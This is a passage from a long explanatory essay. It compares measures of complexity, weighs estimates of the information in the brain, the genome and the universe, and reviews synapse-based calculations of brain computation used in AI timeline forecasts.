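The result depends on what counts as a regularity. Gell-Mann and Lloyd accept this in *Effective Complexity*, calling their measure context-dependent and "even subjective to a considerable extent". Aaronson and his co-authors examine sophistication, a close relative of effective complexity in which a mathematical rule determines what counts as a regularity. They show that when a short program makes random choices as it runs, its output almost certainly has low sophistication, because describing the output as typical of that program already accounts for all its regularities. Brains arose from fairly simple physical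 laws and a very long series of accidents, so if the accidents count as random, a brain may have low sophistication too.

Statistical complexity, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed in 1989, is the information needed to predict a system's behaviour statistically. The analyst groups together all past histories that lead to the same forecast, calls each group a state, and calculates the entropy of the states:

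C = −(P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂ + …)

Here each P is the fraction of time the system spends in one state. With a fair coin, every history leads to the same forecast, so there is one state and the complexity is zero. A sequence that strictly alternates between two symbols has two equally common states and a complexity of 1 bit. Only systems whose future depends on their past in many different ways have high complexity.

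Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman designed a measure specifically for brains in 1994, and called it neural complexity. They started from the observation that regions of the brain specialise but also work together. Their measure uses mutual information, the number of bits that one group of units carries about another:

MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A and B together)

To find the neural complexity of n units, the analyst separates one unit from the rest and calculates the mutual information between the two sides, then averages over every choice of unit. The analyst does the same for groups of two, three and so on up to half the system, and adds up the averages:

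C_N = Σ ⟨MI(group of k units; all the other units)⟩, for k = 1 to n/2

Four units that behave like separate coin tosses have a neural complexity of 0. If all four copy the same coin, the value is 2 bits. Suppose instead that the first two units follow separate coins, the third is on when exactly one of the first two is on, and the fourth copies the first. The value rises to about 2.7 bits, because the units differ but still carry information about each other.

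In simulations of the cerebral cortex, Tononi and his colleagues found high values of the measure when the network had features of real cortical wiring, such as dense local groups with patchy connections between them. But there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to divide even 300 units into two groups, so researchers can calculate it fully only for small networks.

### The same five objects under each measure

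To compare the measures fairly, suppose that someone uses a billion binary digits to record each of five objects: a very cold salt crystal, the molecules of the air in a room, a series of coin tosses, the digits of pi and the activity of a living brain.

| Measure | Crystal | Air | Coin tosses | Digits of pi | Living brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | low | high | highest | zero, as there is only one pi | medium |
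| Kolmogorov complexity | low | high | highest | low | medium |
| Logical depth | low | low | low | high | probably high |
| Effective complexity | low | low | low | low | high, if its organisation counts as regular |
| Statistical complexity | low | low | zero | zero, unless the observer recognises pi | high |
| Neural complexity | low | near zero | zero | zero | high |

Most entries for the first four objects follow from the definitions, but those for the brain are judgements, since nobody has calculated any of these quantities for a whole brain. By the measures of description, the brain is less complex than a series of coin tosses. Pi ranks at the bottom on some measures and at the top on others. The brain ranks first only on the measures of organisation, partly because of how scientists chose them. According to Wolfram Science, people usually assumed that living systems should have the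 highest complexity, and this assumption shaped informal definitions. If scientists adopt a measure because it ranks living things first, its ranking is not independent evidence that living things are the most complex.

### Coffee and cream

Two measures can move in opposite directions even for a single object. When someone pours cream into coffee, the cup's entropy rises until the liquids have mixed completely. But the cup looks most complex partway through, when tendrils of cream extend into the coffee, and looks plain again at the end.

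Aaronson and his co-authors tried to reproduce this in a simple model. They started with a square grid of cells, cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom. At each step, their program swapped two randomly chosen neighbouring cells with different contents. To estimate the entropy, they compressed a file of the whole grid and measured the size of the compressed file. To estimate what they call apparent complexity, they first blurred the grid by replacing each cell with the average of the cells around it. They sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream, and then compressed the result.

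The entropy estimate rose throughout, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Peak apparent complexity grew in proportion to the grid's width, and the highest entropy grew in proportion to its area.

In a second model, each particle of cream moved independently and any number could share a cell. Apparent complexity rose and fell there too, although Aaronson and his co-authors proved that it should stay low. When particles move independently, the expected amount of cream depends only on height and time, so a short formula describes the blurred picture. The researchers traced the false peak to the way they sorted averages into categories. When an average was close to the border between two categories, tiny fluctuations made cells switch between them, so the picture looked more complicated than it was. With seven categories and a correction for stray cells, the peak flattened in the second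 model but remained in the first.

The researchers had no proof that the remaining peak was real. Mathematicians call the swapping rule the symmetric exclusion process. Under this rule, the average amount of cream at each height spreads just as it would if the particles moved independently, so the peak may disappear in large grids with enough blurring. If such choices can create or remove complexity in a simulated coffee cup, a single number for the brain's complexity deserves little trust unless its author explains how sensitive it is to similar choices.

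### The universe in 3.56 × 10¹⁶ bits

Franco Vazza's calculation of the universe's complexity shows how much such choices can matter. He and Feletti later cited it in their comparison of brain and galaxy images. In *How complex is the Cosmic Web?* (2019), Vazza simulated gravity, moving gas and magnetic fields in a cube of space about 190 million light-years across, from roughly 100 million years after the Big Bang to the present. He divided the cube into 64 million cells (400 × 400 × 400), each about 460,000 light-years wide.

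For every cell, Vazza tracked the heat, motion and magnetic energy of the gas. He divided each kind of energy into 200 levels, spaced so that each level was a fixed multiple of the one below. He then compared snapshots about 200 million years apart and counted how often cells at each level moved to each other level. This gave him a table of 200 × 200 transition probabilities for each kind of energy. In the version of the method in his 2020 paper, a transition with probability P contributes:

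−log₂ P bits

A transition that always happens adds nothing, and one that happens one time in eight adds 3 bits. (The 2019 paper prints the formula as −P log₂ P, which can never exceed 0.53 bits, but reports values of 10 to 100 bits for the most complex gas.)

The highest values were at the edges of galaxy clusters and filaments, where infalling gas hits other gas and suddenly heats up. The nearly empty voids had 2 to 5 bits per cell or less. Vazza extrapolated from his cube to the whole observable universe and got 3.56 × 10¹⁶ bits, or a little over 4 petabytes.

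He tested how much the result depended on his assumptions. Changing the cosmology or the gas physics altered the total by at most 20 to 30%, and using a quarter as many energy levels changed it by a factor of about two. He concluded that, at the scale he had chosen, the true figure was between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ bits.

The cell size affects the total much more than anything Vazza varied. The observable universe would contain about 4 × 10¹⁵ cells of this size, so the total amounts to about 9 bits per cell. Cells half as wide would be eight times as numerous, and the total would be about eight times as large if the bits per cell stayed the same. Vazza chose this size because his earlier work suggested that cells roughly 160,000 to 650,000 light-years wide gave the most informative predictions, but the number of cells changes by a factor of 64 between the two ends of that range.

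Although Vazza calls his measure statistical complexity, it behaves more like entropy. If the gas jumped completely at random among the 200 levels, every transition would have a probability of 1/200 and contribute 7.6 bits, the highest possible average. True statistical complexity would then be zero, because the past would not help predict the future.

### The memory of one brain

Vazza noticed that his total was close to an estimate of the human brain's memory, about 2 × 10¹⁶ bits. He based that estimate on *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), which measured how much information a single synapse could store.

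Bartol and his colleagues reconstructed a tiny block of tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories. Stronger synapses tend to be larger, so they used size as a guide to strength. They looked for pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre had formed on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have the same history of signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. In 17 pairs, from three rats, the sizes nearly matched. Across the whole block, the largest synapses were about 60 times the size of the smallest. They calculated that this range had room for 26 sizes that an observer could tell apart 69% of the time. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits.

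Members of the same group later revised the figure slightly. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the synapses into size classes and used Shannon's formula to account for some classes being more common than others. They found 24 sizes, give or take about five, and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse.

The number of synapses is a much larger source of error. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a brain would need more than 4 × 10¹⁵ synapses, or about 50,000 per neuron, to hold 2 × 10¹⁶ bits. The usual figure of 100 trillion synapses gives only 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, about 59 terabytes. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collected published counts of neurons and of synapses per neuron, and even the highest combination gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ synapses. Vazza's figure for the brain is therefore probably too high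 by a factor of 10 or more, and that error is part of the reason it is close to his figure for the universe.

It is also unclear how much of this capacity a brain can use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes between the bits an ideal observer could read directly from synapses and the bits a network can store and reliably retrieve through its own activity. In 2026, *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* reported that there was still no established theory of the information held in a network's connections, and developed a theory for a simplified model.

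Nowinski calculated the storage needed to map the brain's synapses, rather than to record their strengths. Recording only which neurons meet at each synapse, and at which terminals, takes 14 bytes (112 bits) per synapse, over 20 times as much as recording its strength. A map of a whole brain would take between 0.14 and 95 petabytes, depending on the level of detail and the number of synapses.

In his paper, Vazza also cites a far larger figure, about 10¹⁰⁰ bits, as the most information that the observable universe could hold. It comes from black hole physics, in which the maximum information in a region is proportional to the region's surface area. (However, the standard formula gives more than 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole observable universe.) Vazza distinguishes this limit, which covers every physical detail the universe could contain, from his own figure of 3.56 × 10¹⁶ bits. His figure is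 the least information he thinks a model needs to follow the gas at one scale, which is so coarse that the Milky Way, including every brain in it, fits inside a single cell.

Vazza's figures imply that two human brains together hold more information than the observable universe. Since the universe contains those brains, the figures for the brain and the universe must measure different things. The near match between them is therefore not evidence that one brain and the universe are equally complex, and it has no bearing on whether a machine could match a brain.

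### What a forecast would need from a measure

A measure of complexity can support a conclusion about when machines will match human intelligence only if it applies to brains and machines in the same way, researchers can estimate it, and it is higher for things that are harder to build.

| Measure | Same for brains and machines? | Possible to estimate? | Tracks difficulty of building? |
|---|---|---|---|
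| Shannon entropy | if both have comparable sets of states | for a few parts at a time | no |
| Kolmogorov complexity | at a matching level of detail | upper limits only | no |
| Logical depth | in principle | no | in part |
| Effective complexity | if people agree on what is regular | only after that choice | not shown |
| Statistical complexity | if both have comparable states | for small or simplified systems | no |
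| Neural complexity | for networks of interacting units | for small networks | no |

The complexity of brains and machines is hard to compare fairly. Describing a computer chip atom by atom would take an enormous number of bits, as it would for a brain, but engineers never choose the position of each atom. A fair comparison has to leave out such details for both, and nobody knows which details of a brain are unnecessary for intelligence.

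Every measure that relies on the shortest possible program is hard to estimate. Feldman (2006), in *Complexity Measure Discussion*, lists logical depth, sophistication and effective complexity among the measures that no program can compute. Compression gives upper limits on Kolmogorov complexity, but sceptics need a lower limit to show that the brain is at least as complex as they claim.

No measure clearly meets the condition about difficulty. A computer can fill 59 terabytes of disk with random digits in a few days. The disks would then hold as many bits as a brain with 100 trillion synapses and have high entropy and high Kolmogorov complexity, but no intelligence. Vazza's own work is a counterexample for statistical complexity, since he notes that a few hundred kilobytes of code can generate a detailed model universe. Tononi and his colleagues obtained high neural complexity from simulated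 networks in 1994, but nobody would call those networks intelligent.

Low complexity doesn't guarantee that something is easy to build, either. A 128-bit secret key has a very short description, but anyone who has to guess it faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities. This weakens the optimists' argument that the brain's design must be easy to find because the genome is short.

Logical depth comes closest to measuring difficulty, because it counts the steps a program takes and not just the program's length. But it leaves out the effort of finding the program. The digits of pi are deep, yet a laptop can produce a billion of them in minutes because mathematicians have already found fast ways to calculate them. To show that any of these measures tracks difficulty, researchers would have to apply it to many finished machines and check whether those with higher values took more effort to build.

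## The genome and the length of the brain's design

The optimists argue that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome, the complete DNA a person inherits, is small enough to fit on a compact disc.

People on both sides of this argument tend to confuse two quantities. Design information is the information needed to specify how a brain develops and learns, before it has learned anything. Wiring information is the information needed to list every connection in one finished brain.

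### A compact disc and 100 trillion synapses

DNA is a long chain of base pairs, each of which takes one of four forms. Picking one form out of four takes 2 bits, and the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs:

3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 775 megabytes

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. For every synapse, the list has to name the neuron on the receiving end, and picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits:

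10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 450 terabytes

The list is therefore about 600,000 times as long as the genome. Encoding it more efficiently doesn't close the gap. For example, the order of a neuron's synapses doesn't matter, but leaving it out shortens the list by only about a quarter. *Lost in translation* (Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak, 2019) allows just one bit per synapse, and its total is still about 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

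The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Very small brains don't have it. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that a complete table of which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which takes only about 90,000 bits. The genome has room for the whole table, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but a human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

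Human DNA must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of its connections. A very short rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can produce a grid of any size, although that grid would not be very useful. Other rules work through molecules on the surface of cells, which growing nerve fibres use to find their targets.

### Kurzweil's 50 megabytes

Ray Kurzweil puts the design well below 775 megabytes because much of the genome is repetitive. The Alu sequence, for example, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. In *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge, he estimated the useful information at 23 million bytes, which is smaller than Microsoft Word. Kurzweil (2007) raised the estimate to between 50 and 100 million bytes. According to a press report of a 2010 talk, he put it at 50 million bytes, assigned half of that to the brain, and equated that half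 with a million lines of code.

Kurzweil says that lossless compression, which allows every letter of the original file to be restored, gets the genome down to this size. No program has come close to his figure. Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024), in *JARVIS3*, compressed the complete human genome to about 539 megabytes, or about 1.4 bits per base pair. This was the best result on a public benchmark at the time, and it is more than ten times Kurzweil's figure. In 2026 *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* reported 1.47 bits per base pair for a language model trained on DNA, which placed fourth on the same benchmark.

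The repeats save less space than Kurzweil assumed because old copies have collected mutations. A compressor can predict the next letter from an earlier copy of the same sequence, but the compressed file has to record every difference between the copies. A better compressor may exist, since these results are only upper limits on the compressed size, but Kurzweil had no 50-megabyte compressed file to support his estimate.

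A better argument for a figure of that size starts from how much of the genome matters to the organism. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so stretches of DNA where mutations do harm change unusually slowly over evolutionary time. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* looked for DNA with fewer insertions and deletions than chance would produce, and arrived at 8.2% of the genome, or 253 million base pairs. At 2 bits per base pair, that is about 63 megabytes.

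Other methods give different estimates of how much of the genome is functional. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compares 240 mammal species, and *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* estimates how many bases outside the protein-coding genes carry harmful mutations. The highest estimate comes from ENCODE, a project that catalogued biochemical activity in human DNA.

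| What the estimate counts | Share | Size at 2 bits per base pair |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest constraint across 240 mammals | 3.5% | 25 megabytes |
| Selection against insertions and deletions | 8.2% | 63 megabytes |
| Harmful mutations in noncoding DNA | 9.0–9.2% of noncoding DNA | about 70 megabytes |
| Any constraint across 240 mammals | about 13% | about 93 megabytes |
| Any biochemical activity (ENCODE) | 80% | 620 megabytes |

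Critics of the ENCODE figure objected that its definition of function was very loose, since a molecule can bind to a piece of DNA without affecting the organism. The other estimates run from 25 to 93 megabytes, almost exactly Kurzweil's range. His number is therefore reasonable, but he gave the wrong reason for it. He has to discard most of the genome as irrelevant to reach it, yet in 2007 he insisted that so-called junk DNA isn't junk. He also gave no calculation to support his assumption that half of the remainder is for the brain.

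### Why an onion has more DNA than a person

An onion has about 16 billion base pairs, five times as many as a human, and its genome would take up roughly 4 gigabytes. Palazzo and Gregory (2014), in *The Case for Junk DNA*, test the claim that most DNA is functional by asking why an onion would need five times as much as a human. Genome size also varies widely among animals. The lungfish has 40 times as much DNA as a human, and the pufferfish has an eighth as much. Even among the onion's close relatives, genomes range from 7.4 to 72.9 billion base pairs, according to *A Deep Dive into Allium Satellite DNAs* (2026).

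Most of the difference is repetitive DNA. *Insights from the first genome assembly of Onion (Allium cepa)* estimates that at least 95% of the onion genome is repetitive. Many of the repeats come from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. The copies accumulate if they do too little harm for natural selection to remove them.

Genome length is therefore useless for ranking organisms by complexity, but it can still set an upper limit on how much information DNA contributes to an organism's design. An onion's DNA contributes at most 4 gigabytes, and perhaps only a small fraction of that.

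Zador drew a different lesson from the lungfish. He suggested that since genomes can be so much larger than ours, the tight human bottleneck may be an advantage as well as a limit, because it forces evolution to find general rules. But most of the lungfish's extra DNA is probably repeats too, so its size doesn't show that a genome could hold 40 times as many working instructions as ours. Mutation also limits the amount of working DNA, regardless of the genome's length. Each person is born with roughly 70 to 150 new mutations, and if most of the genome depended on its exact sequence, harmful mutations would build up faster than selection could remove them. Palazzo and Gregory conclude from this that at most about 10% of human DNA has a detectable function for the organism.

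### The exchange between Kurzweil and Myers

After the press report of 2010, the biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's reasoning in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argued that the brain's design is not in the genome: "The genome is not the program; it's the data." In his account, the genome holds a set of molecular tools and the regulatory DNA that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells interact. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps to control how cells multiply. Its effects depend on several other proteins, and biologists discovered these effects through experiments, not by reading the sequence.

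Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA. He had mentioned the genome to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In his view, the genome limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment.

Myers was not persuaded. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, he compared the genome to a seed that starts a process. Because later activities and interactions keep adding information, he argued, the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. He wrote that one could not conclude from the number of transistors in an Intel processor that operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word must be simple, and that a perfect copy of the processor would not include the games.

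The neurologist Steven Novella sided mostly with Myers in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), although he thought Myers was too harsh. His main objection to Kurzweil was that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment. The visual cortex needs light to organise itself, depth perception needs two working eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. The body is also part of the brain's environment.

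Much of the disagreement disappears once design information and wiring information are kept apart. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length, the information in a finished brain has a limit:

finished brain ≤ genome + rest of the fertilised egg + laws of chemistry + experience + chance events

Myers was right that the genome alone puts no limit on the left-hand side, because a grown person's wiring also reflects decades of experience and countless molecular accidents. But interactions between cells don't appear as a separate source on the right-hand side. If cells follow fixed rules, a program containing those rules and the starting conditions could produce the same patterns that the interactions do, however intricate.

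The processor analogy fails at the same point. A processor's transistor count doesn't limit its software because programmers write that separately and add it later, but nobody writes software for a newborn. Anything in a brain that the genome doesn't specify has to come from experience or chance, and engineers can give a machine both without designing them.

Myers also objected that every neuron is unique, and that the differences matter but are not in the genome. This helps Kurzweil, because if people reliably grow working brains without these differences being in the genome, a designer doesn't need to specify them one by one. Nachev and colleagues give the example of a circuit in the lobster's gut, which has only 30 neurons and produces a regular rhythm. Different lobsters produce the same rhythm with different settings of these neurons, and so does the same lobster at different times.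 They argue that brains start with a lot of randomness and use feedback to turn it into something that works, so every brain arrives at its own solution.

Novella is right about the environment, but design information depends only on where each part of the brain came from, so there need not be a moment when the brain is complete and untouched by the environment. Novella also objected to Kurzweil's claim that the brain consists largely of repeated modules. According to Kurzweil, the cerebellum repeats one module, made of four types of neuron, about ten billion times with random variations, so its design needs only tens of thousands of bytes. Novella replied that each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

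He may be right, but the genome is too small to specify each of those patterns. Even one bit of instruction for each of ten billion modules would take ten billion bits, more than the entire genome holds. Differences between the modules must therefore come from general rules, chance or experience. This doesn't confirm Kurzweil's estimate of tens of thousands of bytes, for which he gave no calculation.

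### How wiring can organise itself

The connections between the eye and the brain show how development can produce order without the genome specifying each connection. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe, 2022) describes how nerve fibres from the retina reach their target in more or less random order. Neurons then fire spontaneously, and their activity strengthens some connections and weakens others. These changes alter the activity, which changes the connections again, until the pattern is stable and neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain.

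von der Malsburg and colleagues believe that most of the brain's wiring arises in this way, because neither genes nor experience could supply enough information to specify it. They cite an estimate that people take only 1 to 2 bits per second into permanent memory, which adds up to a few gigabits over a lifetime, or several hundred megabytes. The genome supplies less than a gigabyte. Since a list of all connections would take hundreds of terabytes, they conclude that the wiring must be extremely regular and have a low Kolmogorov complexity.

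This conclusion leaves out chance. If random events determine many of the connections, reproducing the exact wiring of one brain could take a very long program, even if little of that wiring came from genes or memories. The argument is stronger if it is limited to the features of the wiring that matter for intelligence, since an engineer would want only those.

### What the genome's length leaves out

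Kurzweil compared the genome to the formula for the Mandelbrot set, a shape with endless fine detail. The formula is only a few symbols long:

z → z² + c

To decide whether a point c belongs to the set, a computer starts with z = 0, applies the formula repeatedly, and checks whether z stays small. The formula is useless without these instructions and something to carry them out. DNA similarly does nothing without a living cell to read it. In *The Genomic Code* (2024), Mitchell and Cheney reject the popular idea that the genome is a blueprint, because parts of the genome, unlike parts of a blueprint, don't correspond to parts of the finished product. They also object to the word "program", since it suggests that parts of the genome correspond to steps of development. They prefer to think of the genome as a compressed model of the organism, which development has to decode.

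The 775 megabytes do not include the decoder, and nobody knows how many bits it would add. The genome encodes most of the cell's machinery, but that machinery must already exist before anything can read the genome, and it works only because molecules behave as they do. Real cells follow the laws of chemistry automatically, but an engineer who wanted to grow a brain from DNA in a computer would have to simulate those laws for billions of cells. This part of Myers's criticism holds against anyone who plans to simulate development, but Kurzweil said he did not plan to.

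For the same reason, 25 megabytes of DNA are not equivalent to a million lines of code. Code has an effect only through a programming language and a processor, and DNA only through a cell, so the same number of bytes can accomplish far more in one system than in the other.

The environment is also missing, though engineers can supply much of it as data. The most important omission for a forecast is the effort of finding the design, which can be enormous even when the design is short, as with a secret key. Evolution produced the human genome through what Zador describes as countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers may need far less effort, since they can plan and measure. But to get from the genome's length to a date, a forecaster must also estimate the computation needed to find a design, as Ajeya Cotra did in 2020.

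The genome gives optimists a good answer to the sceptical claim that somebody would have to specify 100 trillion connections by hand, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence is near.

### Zador's case for innate ability

Zador used the bottleneck to argue about how AI should develop. Artificial networks of the time often learned from huge sets of labelled examples. One system for answering questions about pictures trained on more than 10 million examples. A child asking a question every second would need about four months to get that many. Many animals don't have time to learn even at a child's pace. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

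Zador concluded that animals owe most of their abilities to evolution, which has stored useful wiring rules in the genome. On this view, training an artificial network has to do the work of evolution as well as learning, so it is not comparable to an animal's learning. This part of his essay holds up well, and it helps explain why AI systems need so much more data than a child does.

Zador's claims about AI have held up less well. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, but language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old in language and reasoning. He doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce even the intelligence of a mouse, and proposed that as the first goal, with human intelligence perhaps a small step beyond it. Progress largely came in the opposite order, and machines learned to write essays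 and software while they were still worse than a mouse at moving through the world. His remark that no machine could load a dishwasher is also out of date, since robots have done it in demonstrations, but physical skill remains one of AI's weaker areas.

He also claimed that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. Current AI systems do a lot of intellectual work with networks that resemble the brain only loosely, so the claim is at least much too broad.

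### Squeezing a trained network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, later tested whether a very small "genome" could specify a network that works from the start. They used two artificial networks. The main network performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a much smaller one serves as the genome. Each neuron in the main network has a label made of binary digits, a little like the molecular markers on real neurons. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates how strong the connection between them should be.

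For the digits, the researchers trained the main network on 10,000 images, then trained the small network to predict the resulting connection strengths from the labels. They replaced the strengths in the main network with the predictions, which were less accurate but came from far fewer parameters. They ran this cycle 500 times, starting each new round from the previous round's predictions. Finally, they tested the main network with strengths taken directly from the small one, without further training.

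| Task | Main network's parameters | Compression | Correct without further training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would get 10% right in each case. In the most compressed version, 613 numbers generated more than 600,000 connection strengths. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled these strengths among the connections, performance fell to chance, so the small network had captured a pattern in the wiring, not just the right mix of strong and weak connections.

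They hoped that compression would also preserve the most general features, so that a network would learn related tasks more easily. But a network that started from the compressed digit wiring learned to recognise pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random values, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The compressed wiring from the photographs did help a network learn to read house numbers, about as much as a direct copy of all the trained connections did. The benefit came from the early layers, which respond to simple visual features. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

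In the photograph experiment, the compressed networks also learned their original task no faster than other networks. They started out performing better, but from any given level they improved at the usual rate.

More surprisingly, compression improved the gait of a simulated cheetah that had to run forwards. After ordinary training, the cheetah often tumbled on its head or slid along on its back, which earned a good score. With a mild, 4.9-fold compression of its network, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half.

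These experiments show that a small set of rules can specify a much larger network that works without learning, but not that a genome could specify a human brain this way. The gap between the genome and a full wiring list is 600,000-fold, nearly 600 times the 1,038-fold compression, and even the best result on a video game, about 3,500-fold, is well short of it. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that larger networks should allow more compression, since the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Telling 86 billion neurons apart takes labels of at least 37 binary digits, but a small network built for labels that short might not produce useful wiring. The method also differs from evolution in an important way, because it passes what the main network has learned straight back into the "genome".

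*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) applies a similar approach to networks of repeated modules, which bears on the dispute between Kurzweil and Novella. The networks received a stream of zeros and ones and had to keep track of the most recent digits. In the harder task, they had to report whether the last two digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and the same for the last three, the last four and so on. A module of 20 to 80 neurons first learned the two-digit version. The researchers then added an identical copy of it for each additional digit.

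The connections inside a module could be copied, but earlier work had shown that those from one module to the next had to vary, much as Novella said of the brain. Each link between modules of 80 neurons has 6,400 connections, so a network that handles 40 digits has over 240,000 of them to train. Hamidi and colleagues instead trained a small network to generate all of these connections from the neurons' positions and the module's number, which kept the number of trained parameters almost constant as the task grew.

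The generated connections were similar but not identical across modules, so in this case a short rule could account for their differences. For modules of fewer than 60 neurons, networks with generated connections were also more robust to random errors that the researchers added to the connections. The evidence is limited to two memory tasks, and some of the small networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

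### Short code, large networks

Ordinary AI systems also have a bottleneck, between the short code that programmers write and the parameters that training produces. Zador gave an example of a very short rule that leads to a complicated network: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible.

Language models follow the same pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program nanoGPT defines and trains a small one, with 124 million parameters, in about 600 lines of code. The code contains nothing about grammar or geography, which the model learns from its training text. Training the same kind of network on DNA produces different parameters and a different ability. The model that compressed the human genome to 1.47 bits per base pair uses the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI built for text.

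The 600 lines of code, like the 775 megabytes of the genome, do not include the decoder needed to use them. The code relies on large existing software libraries, a compiler, an operating system and specialised chips. It also leaves out the training data, which supplies most of the information in the model. But engineers built these things once and can reuse them for any number of models, and nobody had to choose the 124 million parameters individually.

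AI systems therefore confirm the part of Kurzweil's argument that concerns design information, since a short specification can produce a network far too large to write down by hand. They also show that the length of a design is a poor guide to when it will be found. Researchers had the mathematical neuron in 1943 and a practical way to train networks of such neurons by 1986, but the design behind today's language models dates only from 2017. Although that design can be written in a few hundred lines, knowing this in 1986 would not have helped anyone predict how long it would take to find.

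## Turning the brain's size into a date

Some forecasters leave complexity aside and estimate how much computing a brain does. They then extend the trend in computer power to find the year when machines will match it.

Forecasters usually measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding two numbers. FLOP per second measures how fast a computer works, and total FLOP measures the computation used in a training run. Neither measures complexity, since a chip that adds random numbers can perform as many FLOP as one that runs a language model. But engineers can count FLOP on real machines, which makes it possible to test a forecast stated in FLOP, unlike one that only calls the brain extremely complex.

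### One estimate, step by step

The most common method starts from the brain's synapses:

operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith (2020) worked through this formula for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten. Most sources estimate 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

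The number of signals is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. But according to one calculation that Carlsmith cites, neurons in the cortex that averaged just 1.8 pulses a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Direct recordings may also overestimate the average, because they tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 signal per second.

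The number of operations depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour matters. In the simplest model, a signal adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. If the way the signal rises and fades also matters, one published model needs 40. Carlsmith allowed for up to 100.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
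| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP per second for the brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Other defensible assumptions give results outside this range. With the older average of 100 signals a second, the top figure would be 10¹⁹. Some simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second whether or not a signal arrives. That requires 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update may take several FLOP.

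The formula also leaves out the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. A simple model needs roughly 10⁴ FLOP per second for each neuron, or 10¹⁵ for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, needs 10⁶, or 10¹⁷ for the brain. Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, cite estimates of the brain's processing rate from 1.48 × 10¹¹ to 3.2 × 10²⁹ bits per second, a range of 18 orders of magnitude.

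### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose function he could best compare with a computer program. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

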